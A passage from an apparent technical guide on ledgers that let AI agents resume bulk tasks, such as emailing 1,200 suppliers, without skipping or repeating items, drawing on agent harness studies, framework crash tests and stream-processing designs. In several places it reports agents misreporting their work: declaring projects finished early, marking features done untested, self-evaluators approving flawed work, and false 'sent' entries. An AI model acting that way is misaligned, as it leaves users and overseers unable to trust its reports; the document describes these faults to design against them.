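The finding comes from a single system, and Petrova and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed it elsewhere. A coding agent also typically needs one file out of many, so it has no reason to request more once it has found that file. An agent told to notify every supplier might behave differently, but if it also stops after the first part of the list, the remaining suppliers won't be notified.

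An agent can scroll through a list for a long time without seeing all of it. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to find the three most expensive of the 20 items in a phone app's shopping cart and add up their prices. The agent scrolled for a while, saw many of the same items repeatedly, and answered after seeing about 13 different ones. Its total was 2,657, but the correct total was 13,186.

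In this experiment, the agent revised its own written instructions after each failure. It first added instructions to read the number of items at the top of the cart, keep a set of the items it had seen, and stop only when it had counted them all or confirmed the end of the list. On the second attempt it gave the same wrong answer. It then added a description of the mistake, including the figure of 13 items out of 20, and on the third attempt it answered correctly, in 11 steps instead of 25 or more.

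One case is enough to show that an agent can have a correct rule for counting and still not count, but not whether the added description made the difference. Comparing the number of items seen with the expected total takes one line of code, so a program should do it and block the run if the numbers differ.

*PORA* (2026) includes more detailed rules for agents that collect lists in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. A list of exactly five entries may be only the default page, so the agent should request it again with a limit of 20. It should add each page to one collection instead of replacing the previous page, and treat only a short or empty page as the end of the list.

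These rules would prevent many incomplete manifests, but the one about the end of the list has two weaknesses. If the agent requests 100 suppliers and the service never returns more than 50, the first page is already short. And in the paging example above, page 7 is empty although 600 suppliers remain. Using a total from another source, such as the number of active suppliers in the company's accounts, avoids both problems.

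### A cursor, a set of IDs or a table

Once the manifest is complete, the ledger records what has happened to each item. Its simplest form is a cursor, which stores only a position in the list. *Resumable Tasks*, from the manual for Apache Airflow, a program that schedules data jobs, gives an example with four files. After each file, the job saves the file's name as "last processed". After a crash, the job looks up that name in the list and continues with the next one.

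This works because the list is fixed and the job handles the files strictly in order. An error stops the whole job, so the job can't skip a file and continue. If someone added a file to the list before the saved position, the job would never process it. If a file name appeared twice, the lookup would find the first occurrence and the job could repeat everything between the two.

A bulk run shouldn't stop for one bad email address, so gaps in the list of finished items are normal. For example, an agent may have finished items 1 to 40, 42, 43 and 45, while 41 and 44 failed.

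| Form of the ledger | What it contains | Where the agent resumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor at the highest finished item | 45 | 46 | Skips 41 and 44 |
| Cursor at the last item before a gap | 40 | 41 | Repeats 42, 43 and 45 |
| Set of finished IDs | 43 IDs | 41, 44, then 46 | Skips and repeats nothing |

Placing the cursor before the first gap is the usual choice when repeats are harmless, because it never loses an item. With emails, it can cause many duplicates. If supplier 41 has no valid address, the cursor stays at 40 for the rest of the run, and after the crash at supplier 612 the agent would send more than 500 notices a second time.

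A set of finished IDs avoids this and is hardly more work. *Checkpoint & Resume for Long Jobs*, a practitioner's instructions for agents, describes the simplest version, in which the program adds each finished ID to a file and reads the file after a restart to see what to skip. The instructions recommend such a file for any job with at least 20 items that take five seconds or more each. Their author had classified 681 texts in about 70 minutes without one, and a late interruption could have wasted up to 136 model calls.

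But a set records only which items are finished. If supplier 612 isn't in it, the agent may not have reached that supplier yet, the notice may have failed, or it may have gone out just before the crash. The set also doesn't distinguish the 30 suppliers in the legal dispute from those still waiting for a notice.

### States and fields

A table with one row per item can keep these cases apart. Six states are enough for most bulk runs.

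| State | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has started this item | The agent processes it |
| Claimed | One worker is handling it, until a stated time | Other workers leave it alone |
| In doubt | The action started, but its outcome is unknown | The agent finds out what happened before it does anything else |
| Done | The outside system has confirmed the action | Nothing |
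| Failed | The action definitely had no effect | The agent tries again, up to a limit |
| Skipped | The user or a rule excluded the item, for a recorded reason | Nothing |

The hardest statuses to tell apart are "failed" and "in doubt". The agent should record an item as "failed" only if the mail service rejected the message or the agent never sent it. The timed-out call for supplier 140 is in doubt, because the notice may already have gone out. If it were recorded as failed, the agent would try again and could send the notice twice.

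The user also has to define "done" before the run. For email, "done" usually means that the mail service has accepted the message. If the message bounces later, the row changes from done to failed. If the user needs proof that each supplier received the notice, acceptance isn't enough, and many rows will stay open for days.

Besides the ID and the state, each row needs the number of attempts, so that the agent doesn't retry forever, and the time of the last change, which shows which claims are old. It also needs the version of the instructions. If the user changes the wording partway through, this field identifies the suppliers that received the earlier notice.

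The most useful field is the evidence, such as the message ID that the mail service returns when it accepts an email. An agent that has misread its own output, as with the false "sent" for supplier 590, can easily write "done", but it has no message ID. A program can therefore reject any row marked "done" without one. An agent could still invent an ID, so a later check should look up at least some of the IDs in the mail service.

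After the crash at supplier 612 and the restart that follows, part of the ledger might look like this:

| ID | State | Attempts | Last change | Evidence or reason | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-0140 | In doubt | 1 | 09:46 | Mail service timed out | v1 |
| S-0212 | Done | 1 | 10:10 | Message m-48213 | v1 |
| S-0305 | Skipped | 0 | 08:55 | Legal dispute | v1 |
| S-0598 | Failed | 1 | 12:19 | Address rejected | v2 |
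| S-0612 | In doubt | 1 | 12:31 | Process crashed during sending | v2 |
| S-0613 | Pending | 0 | 08:55 | | |

Supplier 612 was still "claimed" when the process crashed, and the restart changed its state to "in doubt". If the content can change, the row also needs a hash of the version the agent used, so that a program can compare it with the hash of the current version.

### File formats and safe writing

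The same table can be stored as a Markdown list, a JSON file, a file of JSON lines or a small database. Markdown is plain text with simple formatting, and JSON is a text format for structured data. The choice matters most when a crash interrupts a write or when two processes write at once.

| Format | Crash during a write | Two simultaneous writers | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown list | May lose the end of the list without any sign of damage | One can erase the other's changes | Easiest for people and models, awkward for programs |
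| Single JSON file | May make the whole file unreadable | One can erase the other's changes | Easy for programs, acceptable for people |
| JSON lines, only ever added to | Damages the last line at most | Both entries usually survive, but lines can get mixed up | Easy for programs, but shows the history instead of the current state |
| SQLite database | Leaves either the old entry or the new one | The second waits for the first | Requires a query, but is easiest to count and filter |

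Agents tend to write their own notes in Markdown, but a truncated Markdown list is still valid Markdown. If a crash cuts the file off after supplier 700, a resumed agent sees 700 rows and no sign that 500 are missing. By contrast, a truncated JSON file produces an error when a program tries to read it.

That error can still stop everything. *RFC*, a repair for Claude Code proposed by 4RH1T3CT0R7, links more than 30 open bug reports to the tool's JSON settings file, which several sessions running at once could corrupt. Claude Code already had protection against this, but according to the proposal, three fallback routes bypassed it. The analysis comes from an outsider who decompiled the program, and the proposed repair was never added to it.

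The usual protection is write-then-rename. The program writes the complete new version to a temporary file in the same folder, makes sure it has reached the disk, and then renames it to replace the old file. On ordinary local disks the rename happens all at once, so a reader finds either the old version or the new one. The temporary file has to be in the same folder because moving a file between disks means copying it, which a crash can interrupt. *Checkpoint & Resume for Long Jobs* also warns against keeping the record itself in the system's temporary folder, since the system will eventually empty it.

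Write-then-rename doesn't stop two workers from overwriting each other's updates. Suppose both read the ledger at the same moment. One marks supplier 301 as done and saves its version. The other then marks supplier 302 as done and saves its own version, in which 301 is still pending. The file is readable, but supplier 301 will get a second notice.

lindz0, in *Config file race condition when running multiple CLI sessions simultaneously*, reports this behavior in GitHub's Copilot coding agent: two sessions each changed a setting, and only the later change remained. Imoto, in *I Ran 3 Claude Code Sessions in Parallel for 8 Hours*, describes it happening twice to the memory files of three sessions, which cost about $47 in repeated work. Both are reports by individual users. To prevent the problem, each worker has to lock the file before reading it and keep the lock until it has saved its changes.

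With JSON lines, the program never rewrites the file. It adds a new line for each change, and the latest line for each supplier gives that supplier's current state. A crash can damage only the line that the program is writing at that moment. If it had come during the entry for supplier 612, the file might end like this:

```
{"id":"S-0611","state":"done","attempt":1,"evidence":"m-48610"}
{"id":"S-0612","state":"do
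```

This is a torn last line. A program that expects every line to be valid will fail to read the file, so it should skip the damaged line and report it, as Williams recommends. If the fragment still contains the supplier's number, it is safest to mark that supplier "in doubt".

If the program just continues writing after the restart, the entry for supplier 613 ends up on the same line as the fragment, and both are unreadable. The format that Williams defines prevents this by putting a separator character before every entry, so that each new entry has a clear beginning. According to npm's *json-text-sequence*, a program that reads and writes this format, such logs can withstand even several writers on one file. The undamaged entries remain readable, but the damaged ones are not recovered. With ordinary JSON lines, the program can get the same protection by starting a new line after every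 restart.

A plain list of finished IDs needs more care. If the program crashes after writing two digits of "612", the file ends in "61", which looks like a valid entry for a different supplier, and nothing shows that 612 is missing. Williams describes the same problem with numbers and solves it by ending every entry with a line break. A last line without a line break is then incomplete, even if it looks valid. *Checkpoint & Resume for Long Jobs* calls JSON lines "crash-safe by design", which is true only if the program that reads them handles these cases.

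SQLite is a database that keeps its data in one ordinary file and needs no server. A change either takes effect completely or not at all, and if a crash interrupts one, SQLite undoes it the next time a program opens the file. It lets only one process write at a time. It can also enforce rules, such as one row per supplier and no row marked "done" without evidence. Its drawbacks are that nobody can read the file in a text editor and that its locks can fail on network drives.

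If the suppliers are already in a database, *Checkpoint & Resume for Long Jobs* suggests adding a column for the time of processing and selecting the rows where it is empty. This is convenient, but the selection is another list that shrinks as suppliers are processed, so a program that goes through it by page number will miss half of them. An empty time also doesn't show whether a supplier is pending or in doubt.

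For the supplier run, SQLite is the best choice if several workers share the list, and JSON lines are sufficient if there is only one. People may still want to read the ledger in Markdown, and a program can generate that version whenever they need it. Since nobody edits this copy, errors in it can't affect the run. Whether the model or a program should write the ledger entries is a separate decision from the format.

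### Querying the ledger instead of reading it

A ledger row takes about 30 tokens, so all 1,200 rows take about 36,000. If the agent works in batches of 25 suppliers and reads the whole ledger before each batch, the 48 readings use more than 1.7 million tokens, nearly half of the 3.6 million needed for the notices themselves. Rereading the ledger also fills the context window faster, which leads to more compaction.

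The agent may not see the whole ledger. If its harness cuts off long responses at 8,000 tokens, it gets about 266 rows and, judging by the logs that Petrova and colleagues studied, may never request the rest.

Two short queries avoid both problems. In SQLite they would be:

```
SELECT state, COUNT(*) FROM ledger GROUP BY state;
SELECT id FROM ledger WHERE state = 'pending'
ORDER BY id LIMIT 25;
```

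After the crash at supplier 612, the first query might return 593 done, 3 failed, 2 in doubt, 30 skipped, 572 pending and none claimed. These add up to 1,200, so no row is missing. The second query returns the next 25 suppliers. Together the results take a few hundred tokens each time, or roughly 15,000 over the whole run. A short script can produce the same results from JSON lines.

The counts also show the agent that some suppliers are failed or in doubt. An agent that sees only the pending list could finish it and forget supplier 598, but "3 failed, 2 in doubt" appears before every batch until someone deals with them. The second query also avoids the paging error because it has no page number. Suppliers leave the pending list whether their notice succeeds or fails, so the next 25 are always at the top.

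## Who writes the ledger: the model, the agent framework or a surrounding program

In the supplier run, 1,170 suppliers should get a notice, and each goes from pending to claimed to done, so the ledger changes at least 2,340 times in under seven hours. The model can make those changes as part of its instructions, or the harness can make them whenever it carries out one of the model's actions. An ordinary program can also work through the list, request one notice at a time from the model and update the ledger itself.

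| Arrangement | Chooses the next supplier | Writes the ledger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps a progress file | Model | Model | It can forget an entry or write a false one |
| The harness keeps the record | Model | Harness | It misses actions that bypass its tools |
| A program runs the loop | Program | Program | It can't react to anything its programmer didn't foresee |

### The model keeps a progress file

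Having the model write the ledger is the quickest arrangement to set up, since it takes only a paragraph of instructions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a detailed version for programming. It compares a long project to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

The first session uses a different prompt from the later ones, and its "initializer" agent prepares the project without writing any of the application. It creates a script that starts the application and runs basic tests, a progress log called claude-progress.txt, and a list of features in JSON. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing, according to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*. In every later session, a coding agent adds to the application and leaves an update for the next session.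 Anthropic found that the log and the project's history of saved changes let the agent in a new session quickly work out how far the project had got.

A summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes two of the faults the harness was meant to correct. In later sessions, agents saw that much of the work was already done and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them as a user would.

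Marking every feature as failing at the start helps with the first fault, and it is the part most worth copying. If the agent forgets to update an entry, the feature stays on the list of remaining work, so later sessions won't skip it. In programming, this mistake is easy to correct, because the next session can run the feature, see that it works and change the mark.

A forgotten update does more harm with emails, and it can do so without an interruption. A supplier that the agent has notified but not marked will be at the top of the next batch of pending suppliers. If the agent forgot one update in a hundred, about 12 suppliers would reappear this way, and each would get a second notice unless the agent recognised the name.

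A default of "failing" also does not prevent false entries, because the model that did the work still decides whether it passed. In a follow-up that InfoQ (2026) covered in April, Anthropic reports that agents grading their own work tend to praise it even when a person would call it mediocre. The new harness therefore has three agents: a planner that turns a short request into a specification, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that clicks through the running application and grades it.

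Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what "done" would mean. One stage had 27 criteria for a single part of a game-making program. If any of the evaluator's grades fell below the threshold, the stage failed and the work went back to the generator with an explanation.

In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Its grades became reasonable only after several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its prompt. In one comparison, the full harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the harness produced a game that the player could control.

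The follow-up also removed parts of the original harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to end its work prematurely when it judged that its context was nearly full. Compaction alone didn't prevent this, so the 2025 harness started each session with an empty context. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, and the developer replaced the resets with one continuous session and automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, the developer also removed the division into stages and had the evaluator check the application only once, at the end. Anthropic concludes that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date.

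A better model weakens some of the reasons for keeping a ledger during a bulk run, but not all of them. It will probably forget fewer updates and stop early less often, but a crash can destroy its context as easily as a weaker model's.

A progress file kept by the model works best when the items differ a lot, the finished work is visible, and repeating an item is harmless. Reorganising 40 old project folders is a good example, since a resumed agent can see whether a folder is tidy.

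### The harness keeps the record

The harness handles every tool call the agent makes, so it can keep a record without relying on the model to remember. Two studies tested versions of this idea, although in one the model still writes the record.

*What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATMem, a memory for agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen and tapping. ATMem stores an ID, the content and a status of "remaining", "finished" or "skipped" for each item. At each step, the agent framework inserts the list into the model's instructions. The model sets the statuses itself, returning an updated list together with its next action.

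In one example, the agent had to delete three particular expenses from a list with many similar ones. Using plain notes, it stored the three names and deleted some of the expenses, but then searched parts of the list again and reached the limit of 100 steps. The same agent with ATMem marked each expense "finished" after deleting it and completed the task in 31 steps. This single case was chosen to illustrate the method, but it shows how a correct list of targets can still lack a record of which ones are left.

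The benchmark results cover far more tasks but don't isolate the effect of the statuses. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 47.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, before training with ATMem and 76.6% after. The best other model of that size solved 71.6%, and one with 230 billion parameters solved 73.3%. On MobileWorld, which uses apps that were not in its training, the trained model solved 23.3% and the best competitor 17.1%. But most of the gain on AndroidWorld came from training the model on successful runs by a stronger agent, and by the end of training it used ATMem in only about a third of the tasks.

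Liu and colleagues also built DataScope, a benchmark that is closer to a bulk run. The agent must act on every entry that meets a condition and leave similar entries alone. The benchmark has three levels of difficulty with 32 tasks each. Their agent solved two, two and one of the tasks at these levels, and the best comparable agents solved one, one and none. The strongest competing agent was stuck in a loop in 40.9% of its failures. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent losing track of which entries it had already handled.

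ATMem wouldn't scale to the supplier run in this form. If the model rewrote the whole list just once per supplier, that would take about 43 million tokens, twelve times as many as the notices. The model could also change another supplier's row by mistake during each rewrite.

In the other study, *RunningTab* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the harness does most of the writing. The agent produces a report or spreadsheet from a company's files. The harness stores a copy of everything the agent reads, with the source, and lists every file the agent has come across but not opened. The agent adds only the requirements, which are the facts and figures the task asks for. To mark a requirement as done, the agent must cite something it has read, and the harness rejects the citation if it shares no words with the requirement. When the agent first tries to finish, the harness shows it what is still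 open.

Baek and colleagues compared RunningTab with a plain agent and with three methods in which the model itself tracks the task. The table gives the share of grading criteria that each method met on Workspace-Bench, a set of 100 office tasks, averaged over three runs. The middle column is for agents that listed the requirements at the start and rechecked them at the end.

| Model | No separate record | List kept by the model | RunningTab |
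|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 41.6% | 42.9% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53.3% | 53.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.4% | 26.9% | 46.9% |

RunningTab also came first on the other two benchmarks. It beat the plain agent by 5.6 to 7.0 points on tasks in a simulated software company, and by 2.9 to 12.7 points on exact answers to questions about old US Treasury bulletins. On Workspace-Bench, the average gain was twice as large for the third of tasks that required the most reading as for the third that required the least.

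The list kept by the model was in the conversation and RunningTab's record was outside it, so the two methods differ in where the record is as well as in who writes it. In a further test that helps to separate these differences, the harness stopped recording what the agent read and listed. The requirements were still stored outside the conversation, but GPT-5.4 nano's result fell to 41.4%, about the same as with no record. The change also disabled two checks that depended on the recorded files, so the test isn't conclusive, but it suggests that moving a list out of the context helps little if the model has to fill it in alone.

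The logs show that models don't reliably follow instructions to keep records. RunningTab's prompt told the agent to begin by stating its requirements. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash always did so before they first tried to finish, but GPT-5.4 nano did so in only 56.9% of attempts. The reminder at the end seldom changed the result either, as the three models edited their work after it in 17.1%, 5.2% and 0.5% of attempts.

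RunningTab tracks the parts of one document, but its method also works for a long list of separate items. In the supplier run, the company can give the agent a tool that takes a supplier number and the text of a notice. The tool looks up the supplier's row, stops unless the state is "pending", sends the email, and stores the message ID with the state "done". The agent has no other way to change the ledger, so it can't forget an entry or record a notice as sent because a killed script had printed "sent". The tool can compare supplier numbers exactly, whereas a test for shared words would be useless because every notice contains "payment terms".

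The ledger then includes only the actions that the tool can detect. If the agent can also run commands and knows the password for the mail service, it can send notices from a script, and none of them will appear in the ledger. Only the tool should therefore have access to the password. Baek and colleagues had a harder version of this problem, because many commands can read a file and the harness had to infer from the output which files the agent had seen.

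A harness also can't detect a decision not to act. If the agent reads supplier 77's contract and concludes that it doesn't allow the new terms, it sends no email, so the harness has nothing to record. The agent therefore needs a second tool that marks a supplier as skipped and requires a reason. That entry is no more reliable than the model's judgment, so someone should read the reasons.

This arrangement works best when the agent has to decide for itself how to process each item, but every item ends in one of a few actions that the agent's tools carry out.

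### A program runs the loop

In the third arrangement, the model has no say in which supplier comes next. A program takes a supplier from the manifest, asks the model for a draft, checks it, sends it and updates the ledger:

```
for supplier in manifest:
    if ledger.state(supplier.id) != "pending":
        continue
    ledger.set(supplier.id, "claimed")
    draft = model(instructions, supplier.contract)
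    if not passes_checks(draft, supplier):
        ledger.set(supplier.id, "failed", "draft rejected")
        continue
    receipt = mail.send(supplier.email, draft)
    ledger.set(supplier.id, "done", receipt.message_id)
```

A real version would also handle errors from the mail service. The order of the lines determines what happens if the program crashes between two of them. But even in this sketch, the model can't skip a supplier, go back to one or stop early, because it receives one contract and returns one text.

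Data engineers have worked this way for years without any model. One example is the four-file job from Apache Airflow, which Airflow restarts up to five times if it fails. The job saves only its position in the list, but it could keep a row for each file instead, because Airflow stores whatever the programmer chooses.

Airflow can also recover work that runs on another system. Suppose a job submits a large query to a database service and crashes while waiting for the result. A simple retry would submit the query again, although the first one may still be running. Airflow provides a component that saves the query's ID before the wait begins and reconnects to the same query after a crash. The supplier program could use this if it sent all 1,200 contracts to a model provider as one overnight batch. It would still have no record of the batch if it crashed between submitting it and saving its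 ID, but that gap lasts a fraction of a second instead of a whole night.

Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. He says that most of what Google and Anthropic sell in this area is the work of making that pattern recoverable, secure and easy to monitor at scale. A user who can't program can ask a coding agent to write the script, then run it as an ordinary program.

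Calling the model once per supplier also removes the need for compaction, since no call includes anything about earlier suppliers. The program sends the full instructions every time, so a rule the user stated at the beginning can't be lost when earlier context is summarized.

The drawback of using a surrounding program is that nothing in the loop checks for patterns across items. An agent may recognize 20 rejected addresses in a row as a sign of a problem with the address file, but a simple program continues to the next address. If the instructions contain the wrong date, the program will send 1,170 notices with that date and mark them all as done. It can limit the damage by stopping after ten failures in a row and holding the first 20 drafts until a person has read them.

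A program that makes a single model call for each supplier may also fail on unusual items, such as a contract that is a scanned image or one that refers to the terms of the supplier's parent company. The program can instead call a small agent in a fresh session for each supplier, with tools for searching the contract archive but not for sending email. The agent can then choose how to handle that supplier, while the program keeps control of the list. If the agent can't handle the item either, the program should mark that supplier as failed and move on.

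### Why a framework's saved state is not an item ledger

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that arranges model calls and other code into a workflow of steps. Several frameworks automatically save a checkpoint of the workflow and can resume from it later. The checkpoint records the next step and the values of the workflow's variables, so it does not necessarily replace a ledger of processed items.

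Suppose the workflow has three steps: load the list, notify the suppliers, and write a report. If the framework saves its state only between steps, a run that crashes at supplier 612 resumes at supplier 1. Making each supplier a separate step reduces the loss, but the checkpoint still records the workflow's progress, not what the mail service has done. It also provides no simple way to list the suppliers whose notifications failed.

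Resuming also means different things in different frameworks. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compares their documentation. According to the documentation, CrewAI resumes "without re-running completed work", while developers using LlamaIndex Workflows must make sure that the work before a pause is safe to repeat. LangGraph stores the results of completed tasks so that it doesn't have to run them again.

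Khan then tested how five frameworks actually behave. He replaced the model with fixed Python functions so that the model's answers couldn't affect the results, and gave the functions effects that he could count outside the framework. He interrupted each workflow, resumed it, and checked whether any effect had happened twice. In the most important tests, he also killed the process and resumed in a new one.

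| Framework | What happened on resuming |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | After a crash, repeated a completed task whose result was already on disk |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | After a crash, repeated a completed method, contrary to its documentation |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeated work that came before a pause, as documented |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Refused to resume if the crash came in the middle of a step |
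| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Repeated nothing when it restored a saved state |

LangGraph repeated completed tasks after a forced kill, but not after a planned pause, such as waiting for a person's approval. Khan ran a workflow of two tasks that wrote to disk five times, and killed it once after each write. In all four cases where the workflow was still incomplete, LangGraph repeated work it had already finished.

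The CrewAI result is more worrying because the saved state didn't show the error. The method's effect happened twice, but the saved total was 11, the same as in a correct run. CrewAI had restarted from the initial values instead of the saved ones, so the total counted only the second attempt. In a supplier run, the framework's count of notices could likewise be correct even though some suppliers had received two.

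Khan found another problem when several processes resumed the same paused step. Suppose the company requires approval for the notice to its largest supplier, and two processes both pick up the approval. In LangGraph, both would send the notice. When Khan started 16 processes at once, the action ran 16 times in each of ten runs, on both databases he tested. Over 400 runs with 2 to 16 processes and varying delays, it ran 2,628 times instead of 400.

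Resuming the step again after it had finished was harmless. The danger lasts while the step is running, because LangGraph doesn't durably record the approval as used until the step finishes. If a step waits 20 seconds for a model, a second worker has about 20 seconds in which it can resume the same step. Khan's repair makes each process claim the step in the shared database before starting it. In all ten runs on each database, one process then went ahead and the others got an error. The "claimed" state in a ledger serves the same purpose if the database lets only one worker make the claim.

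The study is a preprint by a single researcher who also distributes a repair package for the faults he reports, and he hadn't yet released his test code. The tests show that these errors can happen, but not how often they do in practice. The effects were mostly entries in local counters and databases rather than real emails or payments, and the crashes were process failures, not power cuts.

The results also apply only to the versions he tested, which were current in July 2026. LangGraph had already fixed two related faults by then, and later releases may have fixed more, but CrewAI's repetition occurred in every tested release that had the feature. Developers who depend on a framework's recovery should test it by killing their own workflow on their installed version and counting the emails sent.

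Software designed for durable workflows did better. DBOS, which saves the result of every step in a database, passed all of Khan's tests on the same kind of workflow. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to continue after an approval, but the delay would probably go unnoticed in a run that spends 20 seconds on each supplier. Khan notes that the caller must still supply a key to prevent repeated effects on outside systems.

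A framework's checkpoint is still useful for restoring the workflow after a crash. The step that sends the notices should then read the ledger to find which suppliers still need one.

### Choosing an arrangement

Whether the model may write the ledger depends on how much harm repeating an item would do. If a repeat only wastes time, the model can keep a progress file itself. If it sends a message, moves money or places an order, the code that performs the action should write the entry.

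A program should run the list if the same procedure fits nearly every item. Each item can still need a lot of judgment, as long as the result is something the program can use, such as a text, a category or a yes or no. If the agent has to work out a different procedure for each item, it should choose its own steps and act through tools that write the ledger.

| Task | Procedure | Judgment per item | Cost of a repeat | Arrangement |
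|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag 5,000 product descriptions | Same for all | Little | Some tokens | Program runs the loop |
| Notify 1,200 suppliers | Same for nearly all | Moderate | Embarrassment | Program runs the loop |
| Settle 300 disputed invoices | Different for each | High | Money | Agent with tools that write the ledger |
| Reorganise 40 project folders | Different for each | High | Some time | Progress file kept by the model |

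A run can also combine two of these arrangements. In the supplier run, the program can handle the ordinary contracts and mark the scanned or unusual ones as failed. An agent can then notify those few suppliers one at a time with the recording mail tool, which writes to the same ledger.

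## Whether to do the item first or record it first

The surrounding program in the supplier run sends each notice and then marks the supplier "done". It could instead mark the supplier first. If nothing fails, the order makes no difference.

If a program sends a notice before recording it and crashes between the two steps, the supplier gets a second notice after the restart, because the first was never recorded. This is called at-least-once delivery. Recording first gives at-most-once delivery, since a crash between the steps leaves an entry for a notice that was never sent, and the restarted program skips it.

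The gap between the steps is short. If an item takes 20 seconds, and half a second of that passes between the mail service accepting a notice and the entry reaching the disk, a crash at a random moment has a 1 in 40 chance of falling in the gap. The real chance is probably higher, because programs often fail while waiting for a network.

### What a crash leaves in the ledger

The program can also write an entry on both sides of the action. The loop already marks each supplier "claimed" before it requests a draft. But drafting takes most of the 20 seconds, so a supplier left as "claimed" after a crash usually has no notice, and the entry doesn't distinguish this case from a crash during sending. One more entry, immediately before the email goes out, does:

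```
    ledger.set(supplier.id, "claimed")
    draft = model(instructions, supplier.contract)
    # checks as before
    ledger.set(supplier.id, "in doubt", draft)
    receipt = mail.send(supplier.email, draft)
    ledger.set(supplier.id, "done", receipt.message_id)
```

| Moment of the crash | State in the ledger | Has the mail service accepted the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first entry | Pending | No |
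| While the model is drafting | Claimed | No |
| After the second entry, before the request arrives | In doubt | No |
| After the service accepts the notice, before its reply arrives | In doubt | Yes |
| After the reply, before the last entry | In doubt | Yes |
| After the last entry | Done | Yes |

A supplier that is still "claimed" after the crash has definitely not been sent a notice, so the program can safely start again with that supplier. "In doubt" now covers only crashes around the time of the call. The ledger can't show which of those three crashes happened, because only the mail service can confirm whether it accepted the notice.

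### How Kafka saves a result and its record together

Engineers met the same problem in stream processing, where software handles a continuous flow of records such as payments or search queries. Apache Kafka, a widely used stream-processing system, stores records in logs, and each program that reads a log has a cursor marking its position. Kafka's documentation describes both orders. If a program saves its position first and crashes before processing the records, its replacement skips them. If it processes the records first and crashes before saving its position, its replacement processes some of them again. Kafka defaults to the second behavior, called at-least-once delivery.

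A transaction removes the need to choose an order, because its changes take effect either all together or not at all. Kafka stores each reader's position as a record in a separate log, so a program can write its results and its new position in one transaction. Suppose a program reads contracts from one log and writes summaries to another. If it crashes while processing contract 612, either the summary of that contract exists and the position is 612, or there is no summary and the position is 611.

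For this to work, Kafka's developers first had to deal with lost replies. A server may store a summary but crash before confirming it, so the program sends the summary again. In the design by Gustafson, Junqueira and colleagues, the server gives each program that writes to it a producer ID, and the program numbers its records. The server accepts a record only if its number is one higher than the last. If record 611 arrives twice, the server rejects the second copy and the program carries on. If record 613 arrives right after 611, record 612 is missing, and the program stops with an error.

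A restarted program gets a new producer ID and starts numbering again, so the numbers don't help if the program crashes. To handle crashes, the developer assigns a second ID that stays the same across restarts. When a new copy of the program starts under this ID, Kafka first completes or cancels any transaction that the old copy left open. It also blocks further writes from the old copy, which may have frozen briefly rather than crashed.

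The commit then proceeds in three steps:

1. A coordinator writes its decision to commit in a separate transaction log.
2. It adds a commit marker to every log that the transaction changed, including the one with the reader's position.
3. It records that the transaction is complete.

The outcome therefore depends on a single write in the first step. If the program crashes before that write, Kafka cancels the transaction and the saved position stays where it was. If a crash comes after it, Kafka can still add the missing markers.

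Cancelled records remain in Kafka's log, however, and other programs read them unless they use the setting "read_committed". Without it, a program that emails each new summary could email a cancelled one and then its replacement.

### How MillWheel discards repeats

*MillWheel* (Akidau, Balikov and colleagues, 2013) describes a Google system that allows repeated deliveries but makes them harmless. Every record gets a unique ID when a program creates it. When MillWheel processes the record, it saves the ID in the same write as the resulting changes. If MillWheel crashes after this write but before confirming receipt, the sender delivers the record again. MillWheel then finds the saved ID, discards the duplicate and confirms receipt.

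MillWheel can usually delete the IDs within minutes, once the senders have finished retrying. An agent doing a bulk task has to keep them until the run ends, because it may be restarted hours after finishing an item.

By default, MillWheel also saves each output before passing it on. Akidau and colleagues give the example of a program that counts records. Without this step, the program could send out a count and crash before saving its state. After restarting, it could receive another record and send out a different count for the same period. The receiver would then have two conflicting results and no simple way to choose between them.

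Repeating a model call causes the same problem, so the loop above saves the draft before sending it. If the program has to send the notice to supplier 612 again, it can send the same text.

These protections raised MillWheel's median delay from 3.6 to 33.7 milliseconds in a test on 200 processors. The extra delay matters to a system that must detect a sudden rise in searches, but not to a run that spends 20 seconds on each supplier.

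### Snapshots and replay in Flink

Apache Flink, another stream processing system, goes back to an earlier state after a failure and repeats the work since then. It needs a snapshot in which the positions in the input and the results so far belong to the same moment. This is difficult when many machines are working at once and nobody wants to stop them. Carbone, Fóra and colleagues (2015), in *Lightweight Asynchronous Snapshots for Distributed Dataflows*, solve it with barriers, which are markers that travel through the system along with the records:

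1. A coordinator inserts a barrier into every input stream. Each source saves its position and passes the barrier on.
2. When a barrier reaches a task through one of its inputs, the task stops reading that input until the barrier has arrived through all the others.
3. The task saves its state, passes the barrier on and reads from all its inputs again.

Once every task has done this, the snapshot contains the effects of exactly the records before the barrier. If a machine fails, all tasks reload the last complete snapshot, and the sources replay everything from the saved positions.

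Without the barriers, the parts of a snapshot may not match. In an example from Veresov, Spenger and colleagues (2024), each process saves its state on its own schedule, and the resulting snapshot includes a message that one process has received but no process has sent. An agent's files can have a similar mismatch if someone restores the ledger from a 12:30 backup and the results from a 12:00 backup. The ledger then lists about 90 finished items whose results are missing. Both backups should come from the same moment, with the run paused.

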